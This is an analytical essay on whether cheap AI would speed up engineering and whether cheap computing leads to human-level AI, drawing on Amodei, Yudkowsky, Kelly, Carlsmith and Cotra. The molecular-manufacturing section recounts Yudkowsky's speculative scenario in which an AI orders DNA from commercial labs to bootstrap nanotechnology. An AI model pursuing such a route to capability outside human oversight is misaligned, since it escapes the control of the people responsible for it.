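AI could still make drugs much cheaper without shortening any trials, if the molecules it designed failed less often. One drug isn't enough to show whether they do, and rentosertib could still fail.

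### Robots and skilled hands

General-purpose language models can now control robots to some extent. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Simulated tests are easy to repeat, but a simulator only approximates friction, loose cables and soft materials, so a robot that succeeds in simulation may still drop things in a factory.

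Google DeepMind reported that, in a trial the same month, a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Picking and packing is a well-defined job, and the company called the trial a proof of concept. If a job needed ten steps of the same difficulty, and the failures were independent, the robot would finish only about two jobs in three without a mistake. That may be good enough where a person can fix a mistake in a few seconds, but it would be far too low where a mistake ruins the product.

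The condition that solutions can be written down is also harder to meet in robotics. An engineer can specify a finished chip completely in a file, but nobody can list in advance every way a part might lie in its box. The robot needs a skill that works in situations its makers never described, and they can only find out how widely it works by trying it.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could do the physical work of laboratory biology while AI supplied the knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports their randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All participants worked on the same set of tasks in a real laboratory, but one group could use language models and the other had only ordinary internet resources. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, against about 7% of the others, a difference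 well within chance.

The AI may still have helped. The group that had it did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without it. Across all the tasks, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty ran from a slight harm to more than a doubling. The models also date from mid-2025, and current ones are much better. Still, almost everybody in both groups failed to complete the whole set. A novice can learn from advice what to do with a pipette, but steady technique seems to come largely from practice, and a novice may not notice which small error spoiled the experiment.

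### Software

Software should be nearly as easy a case as mathematics, and AI models are very good at writing it. If removing the slowest physical step were all that mattered, software companies should already be finishing products several times as fast as before.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their research in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

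The first two numbers would be consistent if coding took 36% of the work behind a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing it took the other 64%. If coding then became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, the whole job would take about 77% as long, so a team could put out 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could put out only about 56% more. The 36% is an illustration chosen to match the result, and there are other possible explanations. Developers might be putting more code into each release, or writing experiments and personal tools that they never meant to release.

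If the first explanation is right, the remaining work could speed up too, since AI can also review code and write tests. But a software project's tests only check for what their writers thought of. A program can pass all of them and still be confusing, insecure or of no interest to anyone. Developers can't reliably measure in advance whether people will want a product, so they release it and see who uses it.

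## The argument that cheap machine intelligence removes engineering bottlenecks

As the software figures suggest, cheap thinking in one part of a job doesn't make the whole job cheap, so anyone who expects AI to remove engineering bottlenecks in general has to assume more than that AI will be clever. The argument has four premises:

1. Skilled thinking becomes cheap and plentiful.
2. Most engineering bottlenecks are, at root, missing knowledge or missing designs.
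3. Better thinking can replace most physical trials.
4. People or machines can build the resulting designs with means that already exist.

If all four claims are true, engineering should get cheaper nearly as fast as thinking does. If only the first is true, engineers will get excellent advice but still wait almost as long as before for results.

### The falling price of thinking

Machine intelligence is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year. These benchmarks, or standard tests, cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later,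 another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing all became cheaper much more slowly.

The 13-fold figure is an average. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on games. The decline is also fastest when a level of ability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other researchers measure the price differently, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

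Cheap models can also run in very large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, though that upper bound assumes they all run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

All these prices are for a fixed level of ability. An engineer can use them to guess how soon today's best AI work will be cheap, but not when AI will be able to do work it can't do yet. Readers who commented on Roodman and Bye's article raised two other doubts. AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be covering part of the cost. And a benchmark answer costs less than finished work, because somebody has to retry the failures and check the result. Checking can take longer than the thinking did, as with Claude's attack on the weakened AES cipher.

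Engineering design also usually has no known correct answer to check against. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The premise is therefore well supported for thinking that somebody can specify and check, but less so for deciding what to build.

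### Missing knowledge and other shortages

An engineer in the year 1000 had the same iron ore, sand and sunlight as an engineer today, but didn't know how to turn them into jet engines, computer chips and solar panels. In that sense, nearly every old bottleneck was a lack of knowledge. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that a long series of discoveries separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first, and that many of them had to come one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before the discovery of electricity.

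Computers can carry out long sequences of steps quickly. Yudkowsky calculated that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one statement every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> statements. A single processor from 2013 could carry out about 10<sup>14</sup> steps in a day. Yudkowsky admits that each step is far simpler than a statement, but the comparison gives some idea of how much consecutive thinking a fast machine might do in a short time.

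The trouble is that people made many of those discoveries by looking at something new, and a fast thinker may have nothing new to look at. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up this problem in an essay of October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be, meaning how much a bit more intelligence would help with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory may likewise have all the intelligence it can use. He lists five things that could run short instead:

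- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments.
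- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit reliably on a chip.

Only some engineering bottlenecks come from missing knowledge, and thinking alone can supply only some of that knowledge. But Amodei expects the bottlenecks to ease over time, because an intelligent enough AI could work on removing them. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals, or help design a bigger particle accelerator.

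He is most optimistic about biology, where he thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. His best example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that comes from the immune systems of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial version since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. The same few scientists also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or expensive equipment. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

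CRISPR is good evidence that a valuable idea can go unused for decades. It's weaker evidence about how many such ideas exist now, because people tend to remember the neglected ideas that worked and overlook equally promising ones that would have failed in the laboratory. An AI would have to find out which ideas work, probably by running experiments.

### Thinking in place of experiments

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he criticizes a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, orders some proteins by email and has working nanotechnology two days later. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the necessary data aren't in them. Physicists a thousand times smarter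 than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations can run fast, but people have to test them against real cells, which don't speed up.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this. If astronomers could think twice as fast, he writes, they would probably be twice as frustrated about the shortage of telescope time. But he thinks astronomy and particle physics are unusual because telescopes and colliders run around the clock, while most laboratories shut at night so that the researchers can sleep. Nobody would leave instruments idle if they were the bottleneck, so he infers that most research is limited by the researchers' thinking.

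The empty laboratory shows only that the instruments aren't scarce. A cell culture keeps growing after everyone has gone home, and a biologist who never slept would still have to wait for it. Amodei's first limiting factor is this kind of waiting time, which doesn't depend on how many hours a microscope is in use.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that a good thinker needs fewer experiments. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for why a battery fails, and each experiment takes a month. An engineer who tests them one by one will need an average of about 500 experiments. A cleverer engineer designs each experiment to rule out half the remaining explanations and needs only ten, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The cleverest might number the explanations in binary, run ten experiments at the same time, one for each digit, and have the answer in one month instead of more than 40 years.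 But even the cleverest engineer still needs the ten experiments unless existing data already rule out some of the explanations. Few real problems divide so neatly, and often nobody has thought of the right explanation when the testing starts.

How much AI speeds up research therefore depends on how much unused information existing data contain and how many experiments can run in parallel. Yudkowsky suspects that people make very poor use of the evidence they already have. He compares an advanced AI to a whole civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible inference from each observation and looking for the quickest way to get better instruments. But he accepts that building new instruments takes much longer than writing new algorithms, which could delay a very fast AI for a while.

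Amodei's view falls between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one, because experiments take a certain time and researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn things they can't deduce. He is more open to 1,000 years' progress in 5 to 10 years, because many experiments could run in parallel. He says these are guesses. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes.

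Better designs can sometimes shorten the testing too. Amodei points out that many drug trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, and researchers need a lot of patients to detect a small benefit. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. Trials for slow diseases such as lung scarring would still take a long time.

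### Why the slowest stage matters most

Suppose that an engineering project spends 30% of its time on design, 50% on experiments and 20% on construction, with each stage following the last. If a stage takes a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, it now takes s/k. The speed-up of the whole project is 1 divided by the sum of these new times. The shares are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any project of this kind:

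| Change | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design becomes ten times as fast | 73% | 1.4 times |
| Design becomes instant | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Design becomes instant, and computation replaces four fifths of the experiments | 30% | 3.3 times |
| Design becomes instant, and computation replaces all the experiments | 20% | 5 times |

Once design is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves almost no time. Replacing experiments saves much more, which is why so much of the dispute is about them. Construction then takes up most of the remaining time, and no amount of thinking will make this project more than five times as fast unless construction speeds up too.

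That doesn't contradict Amodei's tenfold estimate, because he is counting discoveries across a whole field. A field that runs many more projects at once can make ten times as many discoveries a year even if each takes nearly as long as before. But it would need many more laboratories and machines, or much better use of the ones it has.

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that computers can invert matrices, a standard step in many calculations, very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version of the essay, he adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but that nobody has become 100 million times as productive.

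Whether weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, a huge supply of one input helps only a little, because the others are still scarce. In the project above, the elasticity is one half. With the same elasticity, if software made up 2% of an economy's output, an infinite supply of software would make that economy only about 2% richer (1 divided by 0.98).

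Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the American economy on this principle. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. It accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. Their work is compatible with large effects from AI, but it implies that the largest ones arrive late, after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links.

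The main disagreement is about when growth will speed up. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's forecast that output will be just 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by then. A model by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts with that of Jones and Tonetti, allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads from task to task fast enough. They all use much the same formula but disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the slowest tasks. They can't settle that from history, because no earlier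 machine could take on new kinds of thinking so quickly.

### Problems too large to compute

A more general objection is that additional thinking will eventually bring little further progress. Computational complexity theory studies how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes to choose from, and each extra city multiplies that number. If most engineering problems are like that, even a vastly better computer could solve only slightly larger ones.

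The writer Ramez Naam has used this argument against a sudden takeoff. He points out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, and simulating molecules is still hard. He applies the same idea to AI design. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself.

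Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* breaks the argument from computational complexity into steps and disputes nearly all of them. An AI could at least copy itself, so its successor need never be worse. More importantly, the discouraging results in complexity theory mostly concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, which engineers rarely need. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better once somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

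Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94% against the strongest human player in history. If there were no draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. An engineering firm that made slightly fewer mistakes at each of a hundred steps would have a similar advantage over its rivals.

Naam used protein folding to show how hard such problems are, but AlphaFold later got round the hard calculation, so the example now supports Gwern's side. However, good approximations don't exist for every problem, and Gwern's reply doesn't supply them. In a chaotic system, small errors multiply at a steady rate, so each further day of accurate forecasting might require measurements ten times as precise. Amodei therefore expects even an extremely powerful AI to predict only a little further ahead in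 such systems. Recent gains in hurricane forecasting don't remove that limit, but they suggest that forecasters had not yet reached it.

### Molecular manufacturing

The hardest test of the argument is Drexler's proposal for assemblers, machines that would build things by pressing reactive molecules together at exactly chosen positions. With suitable instructions, an assembler could make almost any stable object, including more assemblers, so construction would also become a programming problem. Engineers wouldn't need a new factory for each product, and they might not need many prototypes, since they would know where every atom was. Many of the proposed parts are "diamondoid", meaning they are made of stiff networks of carbon like those in diamond.

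In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, raised two objections. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once, and its "fat fingers", themselves made of atoms, wouldn't all fit. The fingers would also be "sticky", because atoms would bond to them and not come off. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers. A larger tool would hold one reactive molecule at its tip and bring it to the right place. He added that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, already control reactions without fingers. Smalley answered that this kind of biological machinery works in water and can't make a silicon crystal, and that simply pushing two molecules together seldom produces the desired reaction.

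Ribosomes prove that programmable molecular construction is possible for proteins, but not that it would work for diamond. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be.

The argument has since moved on to whether an AI could design diamondoid machines without years of laboratory work. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company argued in an online debate that it couldn't. The computing needed for the most accurate simulations of the chemical reactions involved grows with about the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes ten million times as much. Faster methods grow with the third or fourth power, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that decide whether a reaction happens. Designs that seemed to work in the faster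 simulations had failed in the laboratory. Diamondoid reactions also have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so nobody could tell which approximations to trust.

An opponent in the debate replied that the failure of existing methods doesn't rule out better ones. Protein folding had looked intractable too, the opponent argued, and an AI might find a restricted family of structures for which an approximation that needs little computation works. The critic agreed that better approximations may well exist, and that large, rigid, slow-moving parts are easier to simulate, but denied that anyone could find and trust the approximations without new experiments.

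Another participant proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best engineers have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing power and almost no experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success. The critic gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back. That comparison goes too far, because the behaviour of carbon atoms, unlike the number of fingers, follows from known physical laws. But if the calculation is too large to run and nobody has a shortcut, those laws are of little use to an engineer, and measurement may be the only practical way to find out.

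Yudkowsky's route to molecular manufacturing begins with proteins, which people can already make to order. An AI would email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promised delivery within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build better molecular machines. He wrote in 2013 that if protein structure prediction turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. AlphaFold succeeded at structure prediction in 2020, but as of 2026 nobody has built a molecular assembler. This is only moderate evidence against a quick step from structure prediction to nanotechnology, because Yudkowsky had a superintelligence in mind and AlphaFold is a specialised program that can't plan research. AlphaFold also needed laboratory data, so it didn't solve the problem by computation alone.

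The premise that existing technology can build what AI designs is therefore true for proteins but, so far, not for assemblers. Assemblers would make it true for a huge range of products, but somebody would have to build the first one without them. Most engineering projects lie between these extremes. Existing factories could make the parts for a better electric motor, while a new kind of chip may need a factory that takes years to build.

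### People and organisations

A finished design still needs someone to approve it, pay for it and use it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. In an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but only as fast as people learned to use them.

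Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Some people expect a superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about the bottleneck but should also ask whether trials could be faster, for instance if regulators changed their procedures or if computer simulations replaced some of the testing. That makes the bottleneck partly a problem of institutional design. AI might help with it, but people would have to agree to solve it.

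They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. This is a little unfair, since he lists human constraints among the limits and names nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. The disagreement is over how much such constraints will slow progress. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of his essay but expects slower progress, because it treats human failings and legal limits as more binding than he does.

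Organisations can change quickly when their own staff want to and nobody else has to agree, as Anthropic did when it handed most of its coding to AI. But self-driving cars need permission to use the road, and Kapoor and colleagues say people still resist the cars even though they are safer than human drivers. New drugs and power stations also have to satisfy regulators, who usually get more blame for approving something dangerous than for delaying something useful.

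## The argument that cheap computers lead to machine intelligence

Engineers can benefit from cheap machine intelligence only if somebody manages to create it. One long-standing reason to expect that is the falling price of computers. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, calls this the "hardware argument" and finds versions of it in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and the technology writer James Martin:

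1. Computers as powerful as a human brain will become cheap, say by 2040.
2. Within three decades of that, somebody will use them to build human-level AI.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

That puts the explosion at 2070 or earlier. The dates are only illustrations. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, describe a version of the argument with two decades allowed for the software and human-level AI expected before 2060.

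Sandberg thought it pretty plausible that hardware with the computing power of a brain would become cheap. He thought an intelligence explosion moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics mostly dispute the step from cheap computers to human-level AI.

### How much computing the brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate this. One is to calculate the computing power needed to simulate the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another starts from a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the physical limits on computing to set an upper bound.

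Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He found anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are needed at under 10%. In 2020 an AI chip called the V100 did about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and cost about $10,000, so $100,000 bought enough chips to match his best guess. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, costs very roughly $30,000 and does about 10<sup>15</sup> by itself at the reduced precision that AI models use. Newer chips are faster.

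The brain figure is much less certain than the chip figures. If the true number is 10<sup>13</sup>, one H100 could match a hundred brains. If it is 10<sup>21</sup>, matching one brain would take a million H100s, costing about $30 billion. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the number, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

The computer also needs enough memory and fast access to it. The connections in a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more memory than he had, so his program had to recompute the brain's anatomy at every step. A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* estimated that, because of this, a model with 10<sup>14</sup> connections would need about 100 high-end gaming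 graphics cards, however fast their arithmetic. That raises the price, but the hardware is still affordable. If Carlsmith's best guess is about right, any medium-sized company could afford brain-level hardware nearly two decades before 2040.

### Hardware without a program

A fast computer with no program does nothing useful. Sandberg attributes this objection to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) wrote that software was the biggest bottleneck, because researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Even Yudkowsky, who used hardware trends in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, later gave up both the date and the argument.

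Moravec knew that AI needed software, but thought that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Sandberg and Shulman found mixed evidence for this. Better hardware had helped a lot in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, computers had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically.

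Sandberg's explanation was that important ideas are rare and have to come in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working for ten, because each experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next. If so, hardware could run far ahead of software, and there would already be a large hardware overhang by the time a late breakthrough came.

To answer the critics, a defender of the hardware argument needs some way for computing power to replace the missing understanding.

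### Evolving a mind by brute force

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so a big enough computer might do the same. It would simulate many brains, test them, and copy the best with random changes, generation after generation.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what this would take. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive today. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and another factor of ten covers all other animals. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. A computer that had to fit a billion years of evolution into one year would therefore need this speed:

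10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> operations a second × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations a second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, depending on the level of detail, though the crudest neuron models they mention would lower the figure only to about 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer at the time did 10<sup>16</sup>. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in chips, wouldn't close the gap.

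Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her calculation, quoted in Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), assumes that 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a tiny worm. Together they did 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or 10<sup>41</sup> in all. A hundred million chips as fast as the H100 would need about 30 billion years to do that many operations. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt started instead from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and got upper limits of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> operations, which would shorten that time by at most a factor of five.

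Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by brains. Animals evolved in a real world, but a programmer would have to simulate one. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulation would need to be very realistic, since an artificial world designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Engineers could also skip much of what happened in evolution, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. These shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing between those numbers.

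Evolution's success may also be weaker evidence than it looks that brute force can produce intelligence. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone able to wonder about it will live on such a planet. Shulman and Bostrom think the evolutionary record still provides some evidence, because several abilities evolved independently in separate lineages, which rules out many ways intelligence could be extraordinarily hard to evolve. But with today's chips a programmer would need to reduce the computation required by a factor of at least 10<sup>10</sup>, and working out how would probably take much of the understanding that brute force was supposed to replace.

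### Copying a brain

A brain emulation, or upload, is a simulation of a brain detailed enough to behave roughly as the original would. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain might not have a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument here depends only on how the emulation behaves. Building one would require understanding how neurons work, but not how they produce intelligence together.

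The computing power needed to emulate a human brain looks affordable. The brain has nearly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, so an emulation using the simplest neuron model in Shulman and Bostrom's paper would need about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a tenth of what one H100 can do. An electrically realistic model would need about 120 H100s, and a much more detailed one would need between 100,000 and a million.

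But besides computing power, emulating a particular brain requires a scan fine enough to show how its neurons connect and how strongly, and neuroscientists have to learn which details matter. Sandberg described emulation as "hardware-dominated" but admitted that the neuroscience might stall, which would leave the same shortage of software as before. In 2010, Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists thought the popular timetables were too optimistic. As of 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain.

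### Nanotechnology first

Cheap computers could also come from nanotechnology. In *Total Nano Domination*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a world where molecular factories like Drexler's already make extremely powerful computers. Several countries are racing to emulate human brains, and one succeeds a day before the others. Its emulated researchers run at 10,000 times human speed, so they do about a year's work in an hour and use it to make themselves ten times faster. After another hour they reach a million times human speed.

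The danger in this scenario depends on such cheap computers arriving before brain emulation. If emulation came first, the first emulations might run at a hundredth of human speed and give nobody much of an advantage.

Yudkowsky didn't believe the story in this form. He expected somebody to "brute-force" an AI on the new computers first, without needing to copy a brain. One reader doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough, and the evolution estimates partly support that doubt. A machine that runs one brain at 10,000 times normal speed does about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, if Carlsmith's best guess is right. Doing Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> operations in a year would take about 300 trillion such machines. Factories that copy themselves might conceivably build that many, but a cleverer method would be far more practical. Another reader pointed out that by average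 estimates the supercomputers of 2008 could already match the brain, so what was missing was the software.

In practice, AI has made its progress on ordinary chips.

### Learning from data

Training can produce a program that no programmer knows how to write. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation, data and other resources into software, so training is the most direct answer to the critics' objection.

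Training also takes far more compute than the hardware argument allows for. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label a picture, but training it took 10<sup>19</sup>, a billion times as many. So a computer as fast as a brain might be able to run a human-level AI but be far too slow to train one.

At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a person's first 30 years. OpenAI came within a factor of ten of that in 2020, when it used about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train its language model GPT-3, but GPT-3 was far less capable than an educated adult. One likely reason is that a baby's brain starts with a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, while GPT-3 started from random numbers.

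Cotra's report made several guesses at how much training compute a transformative AI would need, including one based on evolution and one based on human upbringing. She then estimated when developers would have that much, allowing for better algorithms. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that she was largely right about compute, because most of the improvement since 2020 came with giant data centres. Her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the figure was about 200% according to Epoch AI. With Epoch AI's numbers, an updated version of her model gives a date of about 2030.

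Based on those figures, learning at scale worked as the hardware argument requires, but better algorithms mattered almost as much as extra compute. It is harder to tell whether the effects of algorithms and compute were really separate.

### Algorithms that need large computers

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a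 factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total was under 100.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that one of the inventions became more valuable with scale. This was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute that developers were using in 2023, they got these gains:

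| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The two largest gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically, so that each tenfold gain counts equally. For someone with a small computer, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give for hardware.

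These results are only suggestive. The biggest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is tiny by current standards. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho, whose study produced the 22,000-fold estimate, objects that Gundlach and colleagues extended their trend across about five powers of ten. He also thinks better data explains much of the progress. One of his reasons is that models kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used published results from real models, didn't have enough data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

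In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested the role of data directly by combining model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tried, which was still small, better data saved a factor of 12 and better designs only 3.7. They still think work on model design was important, mainly because it made large training runs possible. Bigger models tend to run out of memory or become unstable in training. These results fit well with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, although the method was quite different.

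*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an equation to show what an extreme dependence on scale would mean. Economists usually treat capability as algorithm quality times training compute, A × T, so that doubling either one doubles the result. In the extreme case, capability is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising T to 100 instead increases capability a hundredfold, to 100 × 100 = 10,000, because there is now enough compute to use the algorithm's full quality.

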